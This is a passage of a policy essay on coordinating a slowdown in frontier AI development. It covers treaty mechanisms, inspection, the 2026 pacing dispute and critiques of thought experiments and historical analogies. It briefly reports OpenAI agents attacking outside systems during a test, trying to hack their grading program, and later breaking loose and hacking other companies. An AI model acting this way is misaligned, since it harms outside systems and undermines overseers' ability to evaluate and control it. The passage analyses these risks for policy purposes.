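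The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against gases that destroy the ozone layer, used trade this way. Members banned trade with non-members in the gases and in certain products containing them. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these bans turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game.

In a simple example, twenty countries can each join a treaty at a cost of 10, and each trade ban between a member and an outsider costs both countries 1. If m of the other nineteen have joined, joining costs a country 10 + (19 − m) and staying out costs it m, ignoring environmental benefits. Joining is therefore cheaper only if at least fifteen others have joined. The Montreal Protocol's designers dealt with this problem by delaying its start until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had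 ratified it. From 1990 members also paid into a fund that helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The trade bans were believable partly because they helped the countries that imposed them by keeping production from moving abroad. The case was also easy because the United States, the largest consumer of the gases, had good reason to cut its consumption regardless of what other countries did. American officials expected the controls to cost the country about $21 billion and to bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion even if it acted alone.

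Disagreement about the danger does little to weaken a penalty already in force, but it makes it harder to establish one. Countries that think the danger is remote see no reason to create a penalty or bear the cost of imposing it, and if they are large enough, they may retaliate with penalties of their own.

### Promises that depend on others

A conditional commitment binds each party only if the others join, so no one has to fear being the only one to hold back. In the race between two level firms for a prize of 40, with a 10% risk, a firm that holds while its rival steps loses 30, and each loses 10 if both step. If each can sign a binding promise to hold that takes effect only when the other signs, signing doesn't expose a firm to the loss of 30, and if both sign, they avoid the loss of 10. Provided the promise really binds, signing can't leave either firm worse off than refusing.

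The parties to a conditional agreement need to choose carefully who must join before it takes effect. If ten actors each independently have a 90% chance of joining, an agreement that requires all ten has only a 35% chance of taking effect. Requiring only eight raises the chance to 93% but may leave two actors outside. In the aquifer example, eight restrained users still reduce the danger. But if only the most advanced actor matters, a single outsider can undo the agreement, so the parties have to require every actor who could take the lead to join. Each of those actors then has a veto, and the most optimistic is the most likely to use it. If someone is certain to refuse the condition, the others can also promise restraint knowing they will never have to practice it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, makes this charge against an earlier pledge by the AI company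 Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same.

Commitments can also depend on evidence. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, discusses "if-then commitments", in which an AI company promises specific safeguards if its models reach a certain ability. These suit parties who disagree about the danger, because a sceptic who thinks the trigger is decades away gives up little by signing. The parties disagree again when a test result is unclear and somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met.

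Karnofsky compares the early commitments to the first rough version of a product, which companies should release and then keep improving. This approach is sensible for a field with little experience, but a limit that companies keep revising makes a poor focal point. Waiting for a finished science is also dangerous. Karnofsky warns in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) that the risks may already be too high by the time anyone understands them rigorously.

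### Inspection

Verification shortens the time in which a party can gain by breaking an agreement. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, inspectors who detect a breach soon enough can make it unprofitable, even if no one changes their view of the danger.

To coordinate, actors need something to inspect. Ozone-destroying gases came from a limited number of chemical plants, and large AI training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But a better training method leaves no such trace, so some proposals would put inspectors inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

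METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the extent and limits of such access. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that a full account would give others a roadmap for going faster. The evidence that would most reassure a rival may also be the most useful for catching up. If inspectors see everything but publish only their conclusions, rivals have to trust the inspectors because they can't check the evidence themselves.

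Inspection also can't show where the danger begins, so parties who disagree about that need to agree on a limit before they can tell from a report whether anyone has cheated.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

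Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue. Anthropic would admit such evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

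According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, several rivals supported the call. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

If the heads of these companies meant what they wrote, they may be in a coordination game, where each would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That is good advice for a firm that would do best to slow down whatever its rivals did, but it doesn't address the problem of a firm that would benefit from slowing down only if the others did too.

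Such firms can't simply agree to slow down, because American competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to improve products more slowly looks much like a cartel's promise to produce less. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Trump refused to slow down, called the fears a hoax and argued that whoever wins AI wins. His refusal closed off, for now, the most obvious route to both a law and permission to coordinate.

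On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of a later law. The accord provides for inspection but sets no common limit on capability or speed, so an auditor can find that every company is following its own rules while all of them race.

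China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline may help contain an accident, but neither side can use it to check how fast the other is advancing.

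#### Who gains from a slower pace?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies because newcomers can't afford to comply. It also questions whether the inspectors are independent. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, which was co-founded by Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

Anthropic's possible gain from pacing matters when writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. If danger depends only on the most advanced model, a limit can exempt every company well below it, which would spare newcomers most of the burden. They still couldn't overtake leaders who are at the limit, so pacing would protect the leaders' position to some extent however well the rules were written. The objection about inspectors seems easier to answer, for instance by letting a public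 body choose and pay them.

#### The November proposals

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a link between capability and safety. Under the speed limit, a much more capable model could not help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. The government could block training or release if capabilities passed certain thresholds and safeguards had not kept up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that one company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public, which follows if the danger depends on the most advanced actor.

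Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the new rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. A firm can't pay for a loss larger than everything it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the worst catastrophes.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check either the original or the new training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to go ahead. Embedded evaluators could answer this objection if they were free to publish the dates.

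In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how long the measures would delay AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. Anthropic's 14-day period, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

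Lifland's larger objection is that a domestic slowdown can't last long enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Research would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei rejects a pause because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In Gardiner's terms, Amodei denies both that the lost gains matter little and that the worst outcome of holding back is acceptable.

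ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the US slowing down alone. Chinese companies are about seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. Even 14 months is far short of the many years that Lifland wants. The deeper disagreement is over how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If it takes a year or two, as Amodei estimates, a domestic slowdown looks much more adequate.

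A larger lead over China may not make the US comfortable slowing down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei would widen the lead by blocking chip exports to China. That might give American companies more room to slow down, but a ban that applies whether or not China shows restraint gives China no reason to show any. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's trade bans ended for countries that joined.

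### What would a limit measure?

A limit needs a quantity that companies can measure and that is related to the danger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would agree on a level of loss and commit not to go below it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

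Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps at a loss of about 0.91, and that OpenAI's models became transformative in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Nobody knew in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The advantage of a limit on loss is that nobody needs to predict which ability will be dangerous. The limit only marks off levels that nobody has explored, much as the frontier does in Diekert's aquifer.

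In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but doubts that loss can serve as the limit. Kaplan points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to carry out tasks by trial and reward. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is an index that Anthropic uses internally.

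| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Companies could also learn to game the measure once it became a target. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also fears that companies held back in pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

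Limits on the computing power used to train a model have a similar gap. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a limit at that level would have missed them. Lifland prefers to cap the total computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check such a cap without deciding whether a particular model is safe, which Lifland expects to remain contested. However, better methods would still let companies do more with the same computing power.

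Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and embedded auditors. A combination is harder to game and covers more of the danger, but it makes the line less definite. A company over the limit on one measure and under it on three others can argue that it has not crossed the line. The companies would have to agree in advance on how to combine the results, and those who think the danger is near will want exceeding the limit on any single measure to be enough to require a stop.

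## What do the standard thought experiments assume, and where do they mislead?

People arguing over whether to stop, slow down or carry on often rely on a thought experiment, such as a revolver with one bullet or a ladder in the dark. Each one makes assumptions about what anyone knows about the threshold, what the actors stand to gain and lose, how their actions combine and what they learn along the way. Some conclusions hold for any thought experiment with a similar structure, while others depend on one detail that people may not notice.

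### A taxi and an opening bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse, and compares the offer with an AI company's decision to release a more capable model.

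The passenger doesn't need a good estimate of the risk to justify refusing the jump. If each person in the car can expect to live another 40 years, a 1% chance of death shortens each person's expected life by about 146 days, in exchange for five minutes. The jump would be worth it only if the risk were below about one in four million.

The benefit matters much more. Suppose one passenger is badly ill, and arriving five minutes late would raise that passenger's chance of dying by 30 percentage points. Waiting then adds 0.3 expected deaths, compared with 0.04 for jumping with four people in the car. Jumping is now the better choice, even though the bridge and the odds are the same.

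Häggström points out three differences between the taxi and AI. Nobody has reliable odds for AI, the stakes are vastly greater, and the company hasn't asked the people it endangers for their consent. He thinks all three call for more restraint. But greater stakes call for more restraint only if the possible loss grows by more than the possible benefit. By the arithmetic used for the taxi, an AI that lengthened the average life by five months would offset a 1% risk of killing everyone alive, and people who expect AI to cure major diseases hope for much more. Smith (2026) suggests in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that some developers may accept a high risk because they think survivors could become immortal. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about expected lifespan would take a 90% risk of death for a 10% chance of living another 1,000 years. That calculation leaves out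 the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out.

Consent remains a problem even if the benefit is large, since a surgeon needs the patient's agreement however good the odds are. A driver can easily ask three passengers for their consent, but if each of eight billion people had a veto, no large project could go ahead. Under any weaker rule, some people would bear a risk they had refused. Häggström therefore asks for democratic approval by a well-informed electorate instead of directly applying medicine's rule of informed consent.

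The taxi story also leaves out competition. Passengers who refuse are safe, because no other driver will attempt the jump with them on board. But an AI company that expects its rivals to go ahead will say that its own refusal protects nobody.

### Revolvers, dice and an urn

Russian roulette can be played in two ways. A player who spins the cylinder before every pull faces a one in six risk each time. If the player spins only once, the risk rises from 1/6 to 1/5, then 1/4 and so on, because the bullet must be in one of the remaining chambers. The chance of surviving five pulls is 40% in the first version and 17% in the second. Only the second version has a fixed threshold, with a uniform prior over its position, while the hazard in the first resets with each spin. Anyone who compares a technology to Russian roulette needs to say which version they mean before drawing conclusions from past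 survival.

The comparison to Russian roulette conveys the size of some estimates. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes an interview in which Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and one in six is near the middle of that range. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, but they calculate that figure from measurements, while Amodei's is a judgement. The comparison also misleads, because a roulette player knows the odds exactly, can put the gun down and endangers nobody else.

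Thought experiments with dice make it easy to overlook how many times the actors will throw. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and he put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th.

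That calculation is right if every release carries a new 2% risk. But Häggström also counts releases by rival companies, and if the danger depends only on the most capable model released so far, a rival's equally capable model adds no risk.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are ones that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but people can't put a ball back after drawing it. Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", an imagined case in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials and governments can hardly keep cities safe.

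The urn has no level at which danger begins, because each draw is a gamble of its own. Past draws can still be informative. Suppose the share of black balls could be anything from none to all, with every share equally likely at the start, and that the urn is very large. After n safe draws, the chance that the next m will also be safe is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 100 safe draws, the next draw has just under a 1% chance of being a black ball, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next hundred draws is almost exactly 50%. These figures depend on the prior. Still, someone can correctly think that the next invention is very probably safe and that the next hundred, taken together, carry a substantial risk.

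The urn misleads in two other ways. People draw from it blindly, whereas researchers usually have some idea of what they are looking for and can sometimes develop a defence before the weapon. The colour of a ball is also fixed, but the harm a technology does depends on who can get it and what protection others have. Bostrom allows for both points. He describes a black ball as destructive only "by default", and he discusses changing the order of inventions, much stronger policing and world governance. A reader who remembers only the urn may think the only decision left is whether to keep drawing.

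### The ladder in the dark

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last ($10 billion, $50 billion, $250 billion, $1.25 trillion). Nobody knows which rung is the top, and if any company reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone.

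The story therefore has a single sharp threshold, and the danger depends only on the highest climber. The money arrives before the danger does, and nothing on the way up shows how close the top is. Yudkowsky and Soares give no probabilities, so let p be the chance that the next rung is the top, and W the climber's wealth now. Suppose first that reaching the top costs the climber only that wealth. Someone who maximises expected money climbs if

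(1 − p) × 5W > W,

which means at any risk below 80%. At 79% a rung, expected wealth still grows by 5% with each step. A climber who goes from $10 billion to $1.25 trillion at that risk has expected wealth of about $11.6 billion and a 0.9% chance of being alive to spend it.

The argument works for any increase in the payout. If each rung pays k times as much as the last, the highest justified risk is 1 − 1/k, which is 50% when the money doubles and about 9% when it rises by 10%.

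Most people value an extra billion less if they already have ten billion. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which every fivefold increase in wealth adds the same utility, ln 5. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a climber with this utility refuses any chance of losing everything, however small.

That refusal depends on losing everything. If the catastrophe left the climber with a thousandth of their wealth, logarithmic utility would allow risks of up to 19% per rung, and with a millionth, up to 10%. Treating the loss as infinite would also rule out everyday risks, since a person who accepted no chance of it could never cross a street. A large but finite loss is more realistic. If the catastrophe is L times as bad as a rung is good, the climber accepts risks below 1/(1 + L), which is 1% when L is 99.

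No choice of utility gives comfortable answers on every ladder. Francis, in *Paper summary*, describes an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that every decision theory is either "timid" or "reckless", unless it ranks options in a circle. A reckless theory will trade near-certain success for a tiny chance of a large enough prize, as the climber who maximises expected money does. A timid theory will sometimes reject a tiny extra risk no matter how much larger the prize gets. Recklessness looks absurd on the ladder, but that doesn't make every form of timidity sensible.

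The calculation changes most when it includes the other people who die. Suppose each of eight billion lives counts as a loss of $1 million, which is low by rich-country standards. The step from $250 billion to $1.25 trillion is then worthwhile only if the risk is below about one in 8,000. The gap between that and 80% comes entirely from whose losses the climber counts, not from any disagreement about where the top is.

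### When rivals climb anyway

A climber who stops is safe only if the others stop too. If q is the chance that a rival will step onto the next rung anyway, the highest acceptable risk becomes 4/(5 − q) for someone who maximises expected money and 1/[1 + (1 − q)L] for the climber with a finite loss of L. The table omits any further disadvantage of falling behind.

| Climber | No rival climbs | Rival 90% likely to climb | Rival certain to climb |
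|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected money | 80% | 98% | Any risk below 100% |
| Logarithmic, finite loss (L = 99) | 1% | 9% | Any risk below 100% |
| Logarithmic, infinite loss | None | No answer | No answer |

The last row has no answer because both choices now carry some chance of an infinite loss, so the formula can't rank one above the other. The climber who is most cautious when alone on the ladder therefore gets no guidance from the formula when others are on it too.

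In the last column, the cautious climber behaves just like the greedy one. So once the ladder story includes rivals, it can't be used to show that companies are greedy.

### Is the ladder really dark?

Surviving one step can raise or lower the risk of the next, depending on the prior for where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be at any of the next ten rungs of a ladder, the risk is 10% on the first step and, for a climber who survives that long, 50% on the ninth. A climber who maximises expected money plans to stop after the ninth rung and has a 10% chance of surviving all nine steps.

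The ladder also assumes that catastrophe comes without warning. Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, objects that experience with AI so far doesn't support this assumption. Barak notes that the book describes nuclear reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the many that worked, which makes sense only if there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. Barak expects any loss of control to show up as a rising rate of smaller failures well before one could kill everyone.

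A reply in the discussion of the non-review argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. People can observe and learn from failures before the threshold, but beyond it "failure kills the observer". Methods that worked on weaker systems still have to work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

The events of 2026 support part of each view. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. So there were warnings, as Barak predicted, and the ladder isn't completely dark. But OpenAI disclosed little until the end of July, so its rivals kept climbing for two months while knowing little about what it had seen. Such an incident also couldn't show anyone how many rungs remained.

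### When safety work moves the top

In the ladder thought experiment the threshold is fixed, but in practice safety research might raise it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next ten rungs, and a year of research would raise it by one rung. A company that climbs now takes a 10% risk, while one that waits a year can take the same step safely. Even a company that would accept no risk of ruin would then keep climbing. The advice changes from stopping to climbing one rung a year, provided that the research works and no rival climbs in the meantime.

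Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use another climber to reach the opposite conclusion. An onlooker is certain that a rock climber will fall. Four feet up, the climber asks for chalk, which would help her get higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her is wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. By the same reasoning, if AI is certain to fail at some point and safety measures only postpone the failure until the system is more powerful, those measures make things worse.

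The argument holds even if a fall isn't certain. If a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high one does 100, chalk is harmful unless it reduces the chance of a fall from 100% to below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can improve that much, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage is to cause.

One reply to the climbing analogy is the optimists' hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. A second is to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. A third looks beyond the first fall, for instance to what people would learn from it or to the benefits of the climb. A serious early failure might teach developers more than a trivial one, but this helps only if they survive it.

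This assumes that the climber uses every improvement in her grip to go higher. If she would stay at four feet, chalk makes her safer, and if she is willing to climb down, it may prevent the fall. When companies respond to each safety advance by building something more powerful, safety work can have the perverse effect that Cappelen and colleagues describe. Their story is therefore a better argument for limiting the power of what companies build than for withholding safety work.

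### Two climbers on one rope

None of the climbers so far wants the danger itself, but danger can be useful to a climber who wants something from another. If two climbers are roped together near a cliff edge, one can't credibly threaten to jump, because the fall would kill them both. In the version told in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, one climber instead moves right to the edge and becomes more and more erratic. The other may now give in, because they could both fall without either of them choosing to.

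In the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a shared risk that one doesn't completely control. He describes the brink as a curved slope rather than a sharp edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. The slope gets steeper towards the chasm, but so irregularly that neither the person on it nor the onlookers know how much riskier the next few steps are.

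Suppose each climber would lose 1,000 by falling and 5 by giving in. A 1% chance of falling is an expected loss of 10, so the threatened climber should give in if that ends the danger. If giving in would instead mean losing 20, the threatened climber should hold out, at least against a single risk of this size. The climber making the threat runs the same 1% risk in either case.

Creating too much risk can also defeat the purpose of a threat. Schelling imagines a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day. Each spin may start a total war, and nobody can stop the wheel until an adversary has met certain demands. If the adversary needs ten days to comply, a daily risk of 1% means a 10% chance of war even if it gives in at once. At a daily risk of 10%, that chance is 65%, so giving in offers little protection.

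If the climbers could see a sharp edge, they could both stand safely a step away from it, and the only threat left would be to jump, which is not credible. Brinkmanship therefore works because the threshold is uncertain, whereas that uncertainty usually makes the users of the aquifer worse off. Schelling's strategy also assumes a strong possibility that war can start inadvertently, as RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* points out. If leaders nearly always keep control, the slope is much less slippery than it looks. McDermott adds that leaders differ in their tolerance of risk and their emotional self-control, so two people on the same slope may behave quite differently.

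The roped climbers are a poor model of an ordinary race, where nobody advances to frighten the others. The example better fits the threat of renewed racing that helps keep Fudenberg and Koh's firms at the safe pace, though that threat can be credible even if no firm behaves erratically.

### Are the odds fixed?

In his November essay, Amodei recalls people who imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks this picture is wrong because the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models and on how societies govern them. The question is therefore how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He concedes that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but thinks the right choices can make it very small.

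He is right that the dice leave out everything a developer could do to change the odds. But the odds of catastrophe may still be too high after people have done what they can. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agrees that the odds depend on how people build AI. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

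Amodei and Christiano disagree about how low the risk can go, and a dice analogy can't settle that disagreement. Suppose careful work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 5%. A company can truthfully call that a large improvement, but a 5% risk may still be far higher than the people exposed to it would accept. A careful developer also reduces only the risk from its own work, unless others copy its methods.

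### Changing one feature

These stories are most useful for isolating an incentive. The ladder shows how people who are neither stupid nor malicious can approach a catastrophe, because each step pays them now and most of the possible loss falls on others. This point doesn't depend on the rungs paying exactly five times as much, or on the ladder being completely dark.

The main danger is that a thought experiment can assume a disputed fact. The ladder has a top rung that kills everyone, which critics of the book dispute. Kraus (2025) makes this complaint in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critic objects to the book's assumption that we can learn nothing about later systems from today's safety techniques. The critic would accept that there is an "unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying,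 but not that everyone will.

That weaker claim still supports some of the ladder's conclusions. If reaching the top rung has only a 20% chance of killing everyone, a climber who would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe can accept a 5% chance that the next rung is the top. That limit still rules out many steps. But it no longer follows that everyone dies if anyone reaches the top.

One way to test such a thought experiment is to list its assumptions about the threshold, the payoffs, the way actions combine and what the actors learn, then replace one with an alternative that a well-informed opponent would accept, keeping the rest fixed. If the conclusion changes, that assumption needs evidence from outside the thought experiment; otherwise, the argument over it can wait.

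Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A gambler in a casino can know the odds, but the accusation holds even if the odds are unknown. It also holds if the public would share the winnings but never agreed to the bet. It would largely fail if the developers were risking only their own lives, as mountaineers do. It would also fail if the chance of disaster were 10^−30, Häggström's example of a risk too small to object to. Few people dispute that the risk would fall on everyone, so the accusation depends mainly on evidence that the risk is more than negligible.

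## When do historical comparisons and words such as "race" and "tipping point" mislead?

A historical comparison can mislead because the past outcome may have depended on some circumstance that the present case lacks. People cite the Manhattan Project and the nuclear arms race as evidence of how rivals really behave, and these are harder to dismiss as unrealistic than invented examples such as the ladder and the taxi.

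### What makes an analogy good?

Courts regularly face this problem. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The customer could not have examined the contents beforehand. Judges later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, although lifts and ginger beer have little in common. They did not apply it to a workman injured by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its faults.

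These decisions fit the philosopher Paul Bartha's account of analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes. An argument from analogy infers that two cases known to be alike in one way also share a further feature. Bartha requires that the known similarity be clearly connected to the further feature in the familiar case. He also requires that there be no critical difference, meaning that the new case must not lack anything on which that connection depends. The manufacturer owed the customer care because the customer couldn't check the bottle. People using the lift were in the same position, but the workman was not.

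Counting similarities is a poor substitute for this test. For example, one could argue that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but this added similarity weakens the argument because cold makes life harder.

Even a good analogy often shows only that an idea deserves investigation, not that it is probable. Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each analogy depends on particular facts about the cases it compares. Bartha's conditions still help identify which facts to look up.

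### The nuclear arms race

People compare competition over AI with the nuclear arms race to argue both that rivals will build whatever they can and that rivals can agree on limits. Both arguments depend on where the danger lay in that race and what each side could see.

By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, yet nobody had used one in war since 1945. No number of warheads would have caused a catastrophe by itself. Before the first test, physicists had to rule out igniting the atmosphere, but after that the danger lay mainly in use, either deliberate or after a false alarm. Because deliberate use required a decision, the threat of retaliation could deter it.

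Each side could also see much of what the other was building. In 1949, an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and satellites began photographing missile sites in the early 1960s. When the two governments froze the number of their long-range missile launchers in 1972, they promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Launchers were easy to count because they were large and slow to build.

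The arms race is therefore evidence that hostile rivals can keep to a limit on something they can both count. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that may be dangerous while its makers are still developing it. The OpenAI agents that attacked other computer systems in 2026, for example, did so during a test. Retaliation can't deter an accident, and a company can train and use an AI model without outsiders seeing it. The aquifer also differs from the arms race because pumping is itself the dangerous act, but its users could still check one another's meters.

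### The Manhattan Project

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would build one first, but Germany largely dropped out of this race at the start. In 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one.

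Work on the bomb continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, and in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers.

This supports the idea that a project can outlast the fear that started it. Curiosity and careers keep people working in companies too, so a promise to stop once rivals stop may be sincere at first and still fail later. But the war with Japan is a critical difference, because it gave the American government a use for the bomb that had nothing to do with Germany. Nobody had offered an agreement to stop, either. The Manhattan Project is therefore poor evidence that companies would break a public agreement to slow down. It also can't show what the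 Americans would have done if they had learned the truth in 1942, before they had spent most of the money.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of them by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this "missile gap", and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

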